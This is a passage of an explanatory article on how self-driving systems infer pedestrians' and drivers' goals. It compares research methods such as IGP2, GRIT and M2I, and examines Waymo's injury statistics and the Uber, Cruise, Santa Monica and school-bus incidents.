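Gemini did worse than a program that ignores the video and always answers "won't cross", which would be right 72% of the time. In one clip from New York, a lamp post briefly hid a pedestrian who then crossed. All five people predicted this, but Gemini didn't. ChatGPT was right about all 20 clips from Tokyo, where people averaged 87%, but only 65% of those from Buenos Aires. There are so few clips per city that a single clip changes the score by at least five percentage points. Stronger models have come out since.

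*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) describes ways to use a model besides asking it directly, such as having a large model label recordings and then training a smaller one on the labels. The smaller model might be fast enough to run in a car.

### Which exit will the driver take?

Drivers' goals are easier to list than pedestrians' goals because a junction has only a few exits. They are also easier to check, since a recording usually shows which exit the driver took.

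*Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes IGP2, which applies inverse planning to vehicles. Its candidate goals are the places where the visible roads end. GOFI, the program that infers goals and hidden objects together, builds on IGP2. In both programs, a goal becomes less likely the worse the vehicle's behaviour compares with the best route to that goal.

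Suppose a van ahead moves into the right-hand lane before a junction. If the driver wants to turn right, the van's path is only 0.1 units worse than the best route. If the driver wants to go straight on, the lane change was pointless and the path is 2 units worse than the best route. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods are $e^{-0.1} = 0.90$ and $e^{-2} = 0.14$, so if both goals were equally likely before, the posterior probability of turning right is 0.87.

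IGP2 uses these probabilities to simulate possible futures and choose the car's next manoeuvre. Albrecht and colleagues tested it in four simulated scenes, with 100 variations of each. The probability of the true goal rose as the other vehicle's manoeuvre unfolded. In two of the scenes it did so even when they deleted the whole lane change from the record and the program had to fill the gap. They compared average driving times in seconds with those of two planners that don't infer goals:

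| Planner | Slower car ahead | Junction | Roundabout | Merging into a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGP2 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Assumes other vehicles keep their speed | 6.0 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Always waits for priority traffic | 6.0 | 12.9 | 10.9 | 16.8 |

At the junction, another vehicle slowed down and stopped. This made sense only if its goal was to turn across the oncoming lane, so IGP2 predicted that it would wait for an oncoming car and used the gap to pull out. A person can read and check an explanation like this. Albrecht and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) and *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describe ways to generate such explanations automatically from IGP2's decisions.

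A readable explanation can still be wrong. When a vehicle in the queue stopped and left a gap, IGP2 inferred that its driver was letting the car in. Hanna and colleagues point out that a driver may leave such a gap because they want to turn and are waiting for a vehicle that the car can't see.

How a planner uses uncertain goals also matters. A version of IGP2 that considered only the most likely goal was slightly faster than the full version in the roundabout and the queue. But when Albrecht and colleagues made the other vehicle suddenly accelerate and go straight on, this version collided in 2 to 3% of runs, and the full version in none. The other vehicles in these tests chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 used for planning, which made their goals easier to infer than those of real drivers.

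### Rules learned from real junctions

Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) tested their goal recognition method, GRIT, on overhead recordings of three German junctions and a roundabout. GRIT replaces the planner with decision trees, which are series of simple questions learned from earlier traffic, such as whether the vehicle is in the correct lane for an exit, how fast it is going and whether it is angled to the left. The likelihood of the exit starts at 0.5, and each answer multiplies it by a weight.

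At one junction, being in the correct lane for going straight on has a weight of 1.97. If the vehicle is also angled to the left by more than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), that has a weight of 0.30, and the likelihood of going straight on is 0.291. The calculation itself serves as the explanation, since the lane suggests going straight on but the angle suggests a left turn.

Because the trees are so simple, a program can prove statements about them for every possible input. Brewitt and colleagues proved that a vehicle in the left-turn lane at this junction always gets "left turn" as its most likely goal. The matching statement for the straight-on lane is false. The program found that GRIT gives a stationary vehicle far from the junction and angled slightly to the left only a 20% chance of going straight on. Such a proof shows that GRIT will behave as its designers expect, but drivers may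 still behave unexpectedly.

All the methods that used the vehicle's movements became more accurate as the manoeuvre unfolded. The most accurate was a recurrent neural network trained to predict the exit directly. GRIT was about as good at two of the sites and slightly worse at the other two. IGP2 was less accurate than both and too slow for real time. At one junction, its planner found no route to the true exit in 10% of cases, so it gave that exit a probability of zero. The most accurate method in this comparison therefore did not compute what a sensible driver would do. However, GRIT and the recurrent network had the advantage of being trained on each site separately, while IGP2 should need only a map to work at a new junction.

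### Predicting the path instead

Trajectory forecasting uses a map and everyone's recent movements to predict where each road user will be over the next few seconds, without using a list of goals. Researchers measure how far the predicted positions are from the true ones. If a prediction is off by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres at three successive moments, the average error is 0.2 metres and the final error is 0.3 metres.

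Many forecasters still use something like a goal. TNT, for example, first predicts possible end points and then a path to each. A forecaster that predicts one path to the left and another straight ahead has in effect distinguished two goals without labelling them.

*Anticipating others' behavior on the road*, an MIT article by Zewe (2022), describes M2I, a forecaster that considers who will give way. Given two road users, one network predicts which will pass and which will yield. A second predicts the passer's path without regard to the yielder, and a third predicts the yielder's path given the passer's. M2I keeps the six most likely pairs of paths for the next eight seconds. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains millions of traffic scenes, M2I was more accurate than the forecasters it was compared with, including one from Waymo, and its predicted paths overlapped least often.

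If the car is the passer, M2I predicts that the woman at the kerb will wait, without needing to represent why. But it assumes that only one of the two road users influences the other, so it can't handle a junction where neither driver knows who should go first and both edge forward.

A forecaster's accuracy also depends on its training data. *DeepUrban* (2026) provides aerial recordings of busy urban traffic. Adding them to the training data improved forecasts by up to 44% on nuScenes, a dataset recorded from cars.

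### Walkers who adjust to one another

When two people meet on a path, where each one steps depends on what they expect the other to do. Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, modelled this by giving each walker a separate reward function, with weights for how much that person cares about things such as keeping their distance or arriving quickly. The program starts with guesses at these weights and computes how the walkers would move if each responded well to the others. It then adjusts one walker's weights at a time until the computed paths match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

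They recorded pedestrians with a lidar at a busy campus crossing and also used older recordings of crowds. These are average errors in metres, followed by final errors:

| Method | Campus crossing | Average of five older sets |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function for everybody | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 1.17 |
| Separate reward functions | 0.26 / 0.60 | 0.22 / 0.36 |
| Trajectron++ (forecaster) | 0.29 / 0.75 | 0.20 / 0.41 |
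| Expert-Goals (forecaster that uses end points) | 0.29 / 0.69 | 0.19 / 0.36 |

Separate reward functions were much better than a single one, and about as good as the best forecasters. But the campus result is weak evidence that people adjusted to each other. After discarding unsuitable data, Chandra and colleagues had only 20 individual paths, five in each direction. They made 500 scenes by taking every possible combination of three paths from different directions. Unless all these people were at the crossing at the same time, many of the scenes combine people who never met and so couldn't have reacted to each other.

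The reward functions also include the distance to each walker's goal, so the method requires a goal for each walker. If those goals came from the ends of the recorded paths, the method used information that the forecasters lacked.

### Does naming the goal add anything?

If a forecaster already predicts the woman's path well, it may seem pointless to work out her goal too. Rasouli and colleagues tested this on PIE by giving a path forecaster extra inputs. The errors are squared distances in pixels, over the next 1.5 seconds:

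| What the forecaster used | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions | 636 | – |
| Past positions and estimated intention | 611 | 4% |
| Past positions and the car's predicted speed | 572 | 10% |
| All three | 559 | 12% |

Intention reduced the forecaster's error a little, but the car's speed reduced it more. Once the forecaster had the speed, adding intention reduced the error by only another 2%. When the forecaster used the viewers' intention ratings and the car's true future speed instead of estimates, the error fell to 473, so better estimates would help. The test doesn't show how much of that gain came from intention.

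Predicting a pedestrian's path also helps predict whether they will cross. When Landry and Akhloufi removed the predicted path from one part of TrajFusionNet+, its F-score on PIE fell from 0.87 to 0.84. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) reports gains of 5 to 25% from predicting intention and action together, but these gains are over other programs, which may also have differed in other ways.

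Brewitt and colleagues came closest to comparing the two approaches directly. They had a forecaster predict 100 paths for each vehicle, and took the share of paths ending nearest to each exit as the probability of that exit. This was much less accurate than GRIT until the vehicle had almost reached its exit. However, the forecaster dates from 2019 and predicted only four seconds at a time, so they had to chain its predictions together to reach the exits. IGP2's shorter driving times don't show which approach is better either, because the competing planners used very simple predictions instead of a learned forecaster.

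Hanna and colleagues give a different reason for inferring goals: learned forecasters can be very accurate, but may do badly in conditions unlike those they trained on. The drops in the joint test on JAAD and PIE fit this warning. But the programs in that test were predicting whether people would cross, so learning to predict an intention doesn't by itself solve the problem.

Over the next second or two, then, naming a goal adds little to a good forecast. It matters much more when the car has to decide whom to help. In PIE, 1,328 people didn't cross and weren't going to, as far as the recording shows. A perfect forecaster would predict that all of them stay off the road in front of the car, which might then drive on. Yet by the viewers' ratings, 898 of them, or 68%, wanted to cross. With the earlier figures of 4 seconds lost and 10 saved, the expected benefit of giving way is 6.8 seconds,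 so a car with a social weight of 1 should do it. (Some of these people may have been waiting at a red light, where giving way wouldn't help them.)

A forecaster could get around this without naming a goal by predicting the woman's path twice, once for a car that slows down and once for a car that doesn't. If she crosses only in the first case, the predictions show that her crossing depends on the car slowing down, which is all the car needs. M2I already predicts one road user's path given another's. But this approach works only if the forecaster has learned how people respond to cars, and recordings are a poor source for that.

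### How would she have reacted to a different car?

Suppose a set of traffic recordings shows 100 pedestrians at the kerb. Drivers slowed down for 50 of them, and 40 of those crossed. Drivers kept their speed for the other 50, and only 10 of those crossed. Slowing down seems to make pedestrians more likely to cross.

That may be right. Perhaps the pedestrians are all alike, and each has an 80% chance of crossing if the driver slows down and a 20% chance otherwise. But perhaps 50 of them were determined to cross whatever the driver did, the other 50 were never going to, and drivers were fairly good at telling them apart. Both explanations fit the recordings equally well. But if a new car never slows down, 20 people would step out in front of it under the first explanation and 50 under the second.

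More footage of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because the drivers' choices would still depend on what they noticed about the pedestrians. Recording everything the drivers could see, such as a glance or a step forward, and comparing pedestrians who looked equally likely to cross would help. The car could also vary when it starts to slow down, at safe distances, so that the timing doesn't depend on the pedestrian. Bergerault and colleagues' proposal that an observer vary its own behaviour would serve the same purpose.

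In a simulator, pedestrians can respond to the car, but someone has to supply their responses. M2I presents its model as a possible way to simulate realistic road users for testing driving software. If the model learned from recordings like those of the 100 pedestrians above, its simulated pedestrians might step out because the car slows down, even though the real drivers slowed down because pedestrians were about to step out.

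## Cars in service: injury rates and crash investigations

People who meet a driverless taxi on the street can react to it, unlike people in traffic recordings. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet and runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, publishes its taxis' mileage and how often they are in crashes that injure someone. According to Waymo, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. Seven of their crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with an estimated 93 for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places.

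### Where the 93 comes from

Waymo bases this estimate on police records. It counts the passenger vehicles involved in crashes in the counties where its taxis operate, excluding freeways, and divides by the miles such vehicles drove there. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so it weights each district by how much Waymo's taxis drive there. Finally, it corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that human drivers don't report to the police, because Waymo has to report all of its own.

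The last correction makes only a small difference. If the police hear of 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the 93 expected crashes correspond to about 63 in police records. Measured against 63, the taxis' 7 crashes are a reduction of 89% instead of 93%. Chance doesn't explain the reduction, because with a count of 7 the underlying number could plausibly be from 3 to 14, and even 14 is 85% below 93.

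Other differences are harder to correct. Crashes are more common late at night, but the mileage records for human drivers are annual averages, so Waymo can't compare people and taxis driving at the same hours. The 32% is also a national figure, and the true share may vary by city.

### A count from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent non-profit organisation that crash-tests cars, made its own comparison, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others had filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, which few people would report to the police, so the researchers judged for each of 736 crashes whether a reasonable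 person would have reported it. They counted any crash in which an airbag went off and left out cases where somebody complained of pain but walked away.

Only 22% of the crashes passed this test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results varied widely by city: 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

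Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. This is compatible with the IIHS figure of 35%, which includes crashes that only damaged property and covers an earlier period.

Sorting crashes by hand involves judgement, and a stricter or looser standard would change the result. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* reports two further limitations. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The taxis also often drive empty, so fewer people inside can get hurt. Empty seats don't protect pedestrians, so this can't explain the difference between 7 and 93. The IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

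### Why low injury rates say little about inference

Waymo also breaks down its injury crashes by type. These are some of the figures:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
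| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

The reduction is largest in the last row, which covers crashes such as a car hitting a lamp post. In these crashes there is usually nobody whose goal the driver could have misjudged. A driver that never drinks, looks at a phone or speeds can evidently avoid nearly all of them without inferring anything about anyone else. The same habits might account for most of the reduction in pedestrian injuries or for little of it, and we can't tell which from the table.

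According to the Inquirer, the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Constant attention and fast braking prevent a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, but have much less effect on whether it is hit from behind.

A fairer test of inference would compare the taxis with drivers who are sober and watching the road. Waymo uses such a driver as a standard when it studies individual conflicts, but it can't calculate a crash rate for these drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive. The comparison would also need to control for speed, since a slower car stops in a shorter distance whether or not it infers other people's goals. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* cites a researcher named Riggs, who points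 out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit and that many people in school zones don't.

To isolate the effect of inference, a company would have to run two versions of its software that differ only in how they predict what other road users will do. Something close to this happened by accident in 2025, and self-driving cars illegally passed a series of school buses. Three earlier crashes show other ways that detecting people and predicting their actions can go wrong.

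### Tempe: a goal that wasn't on the list

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency with no power to regulate, investigated the crash.

Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 40 mph, its speed shortly before the crash, the car would cover 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. With the same braking assumed earlier for the car passing the van, it would have needed about 36 metres to stop, so it could have avoided her if the software had predicted her path at least two seconds before impact.

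The label kept changing, and "vehicle" and "other" were among those used, Smart Cities Dive reports. Each label leads to a different prediction. A vehicle will probably continue along its lane. Something that is neither a vehicle nor a person has no obvious goal, so the natural guess is that it will stay where it is, which here means mistaking an agent for an object. Neither prediction allows for a person walking across the road.

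According to *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, the software also reset its tracking whenever it reclassified her. This erased the record of her movement, which could have corrected the classifications. A person crossing at 1.4 metres per second covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, enough to make their direction clear. If the record restarts every half second, it never contains more than 70 centimetres of movement.

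One and a half seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software treated her as a stationary obstacle and planned to steer around her. Moments later it classified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 21 metres from her.

Another reason the software didn't expect her to cross, according to Smart Cities Dive, was that she wasn't at a pedestrian crossing. In goal-recognition terms, the software's list of candidate goals didn't include "cross here".

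According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This supports the view that classification and prediction were decisive, although Uber was describing its own product and had also made many other changes. The crash had other causes too. The developers had switched off the software's emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically, so the car slowed only gradually, and the operator was looking at her phone.

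### San Francisco: a woman under the car

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 involved an earlier step, keeping track of who is there. A human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her too. The engineering firm Exponent concluded in its technical review that the taxi couldn't have predicted the first collision (summarised in Carrier Management, 2024).

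The taxi's next actions were avoidable. The woman fell, most of her body dropped out of the lidar's view, and a left wheel ran over her before the taxi stopped. The software then classified the impact as a collision from the side. Cruise's cars pulled over after many kinds of collision to clear the road, and this one did too, dragging her 20 feet and causing severe injuries (Fortune, 2024).

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track her. It also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb and so had no reason to pull over.

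The software had detected a person directly in front of the car and then lost track of her, but a person can't vanish. If the taxi had kept allowing for her presence while she was out of view, as Chen, Huang and Chen's simulated car did with hidden pedestrians, it would have had a strong reason to stay put, even without inferring her goal.

The case also shows how much outsiders depend on what companies disclose. According to Fortune, Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, and the report that it had dragged her came later. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Cruise acknowledges that its cars might wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in their path.

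### Santa Monica: how slow is slow enough?

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi that had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, turned into the next street and hit a nine-year-old girl. She had minor injuries.

The official accounts differ slightly. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the girl ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based on video, describes five cars queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car, on the side facing away from the taxi, and crossed quickly in front of that car and behind a Chevrolet Suburban. In both accounts,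 a large vehicle hid her until she was nearly in the taxi's path.

Waymo says the taxi detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, cited in its statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both brake equally hard, at 6 m/s², the human starts braking about a third of a second later than the taxi. The taxi's advantage in this comparison therefore comes from reacting faster once the girl was in view. The comparison doesn't show how fast an attentive person would have been driving beforehand.

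NHTSA's question is about exactly that. It wants to know whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children about. A small difference in speed might have been enough. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, here $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a taxi approaching at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. (This treats the reported speeds as exact and ignores how far she would have moved in the meantime.)

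The crash happened where the speed limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a school zone with a 15 mph limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the taxi was probably speeding inside the zone moments earlier. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't say so, and the taxi could have reached 17 mph by accelerating gently after leaving the zone.

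Goal inference could have helped here before anybody was visible. Most children who arrive by car at 8:30 want to get to the school, and the direct route for those on the far side of the street is across it. A car that took this into account would estimate the chance of somebody stepping out at well above the 2% assumed earlier for an ordinary parked van. But a fixed rule to drive at 15 mph near schools in the morning would also slow the car, without any inference. If the taxi had passed slowly and stopped in time, nobody could have told from its behaviour whether it was inferring goals or following such a rule.

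As of early November 2026, neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion.

### The woman crouching beside the car

In late 2025, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco ran over and killed KitKat, a cat well known in his neighbourhood. According to the Los Angeles Times, video shows that KitKat stayed under the stationary taxi for several seconds before it pulled away, and that a woman was crouching beside the taxi, trying to lure him out. Critics said that a human driver would easily have noticed something was wrong.

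Their point is about inferring a goal. The taxi's sensors may have had no view of the cat, but the woman's behaviour was evidence that he was there, much as an oncoming driver's braking is evidence of somebody behind a van. In an invented example, an animal is under the car at 100 of a million stops, and somebody crouches next to the car at 30 of those 100. At another 270 stops, people crouch there to tie a shoelace or pick something up. Seeing somebody crouch then raises the probability of an animal underneath from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, which is easily enough to justify waiting a few seconds.

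The video can't show which step failed. The software may have missed the woman, or detected her and inferred nothing from her posture, or treated her only as somebody to avoid hitting, which it did avoid. The injury rates above count only people, so they don't include KitKat's death.

### School buses: a considerate mistake

Every US state requires drivers going either way on a two-lane road to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Waymo taxi drove around a stopped bus, close to students who were getting off. That December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

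NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its taxis drove past stopped school buses. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting the intended behaviour of other agents. Taxis with this software would stop for a bus, but the software sometimes inferred that the taxi was blocking the bus, and the taxi drove on to let it proceed while its lights were still flashing.

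The taxi detected the bus, inferred that its driver wanted to move off, and took that goal into account. The inference was wrong, since the driver wanted to stay until the children were safely on or off. Taking the supposed goal into account made things worse, because a taxi that gave no weight to delaying buses would have stayed where it was.

This is the closest the public record comes to isolating the effect of inference. The feature for keeping out of a bus's way already existed, and by Waymo's account it caused no trouble until the predictions changed. But the explanation is Waymo's own, and it can't account for every violation. Waymo dates the first event of this kind to 22 September 2025. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the city's school district has videos going back to the first week of classes in August.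 Blad's (2026) *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May.

Waymo installed a software update in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. This changes how the car ranks its goals but may not fix the faulty inference, although the update also included other, unspecified improvements around school buses.

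The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a taxi in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January 2026. The taxi prompted a remote human assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Four human drivers had already passed the bus while the taxi waited, and a fifth passed it after the taxi did. A program that infers road conditions from other drivers' behavior would have taken their actions as evidence that the signals were off.

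Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. FOX 7 reports that Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 violations that school year, 24 of them to Waymo. These counts don't show whether people or Waymo's taxis do it more often, because we don't know how often each meets a stopped bus. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police force, instead compared repeat violations, saying that about 98% of the people who got a violation in the first semester didn't get a second. A driver who misjudges a bus can learn from the fine, but Waymo's taxis share their software, so the same mistake can recur in every car until engineers correct it. The correction then reaches the whole fleet within days.

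On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA also plans to find out what caused the later incidents, and its findings may show whether the taxis were still misjudging what bus drivers meant to do.
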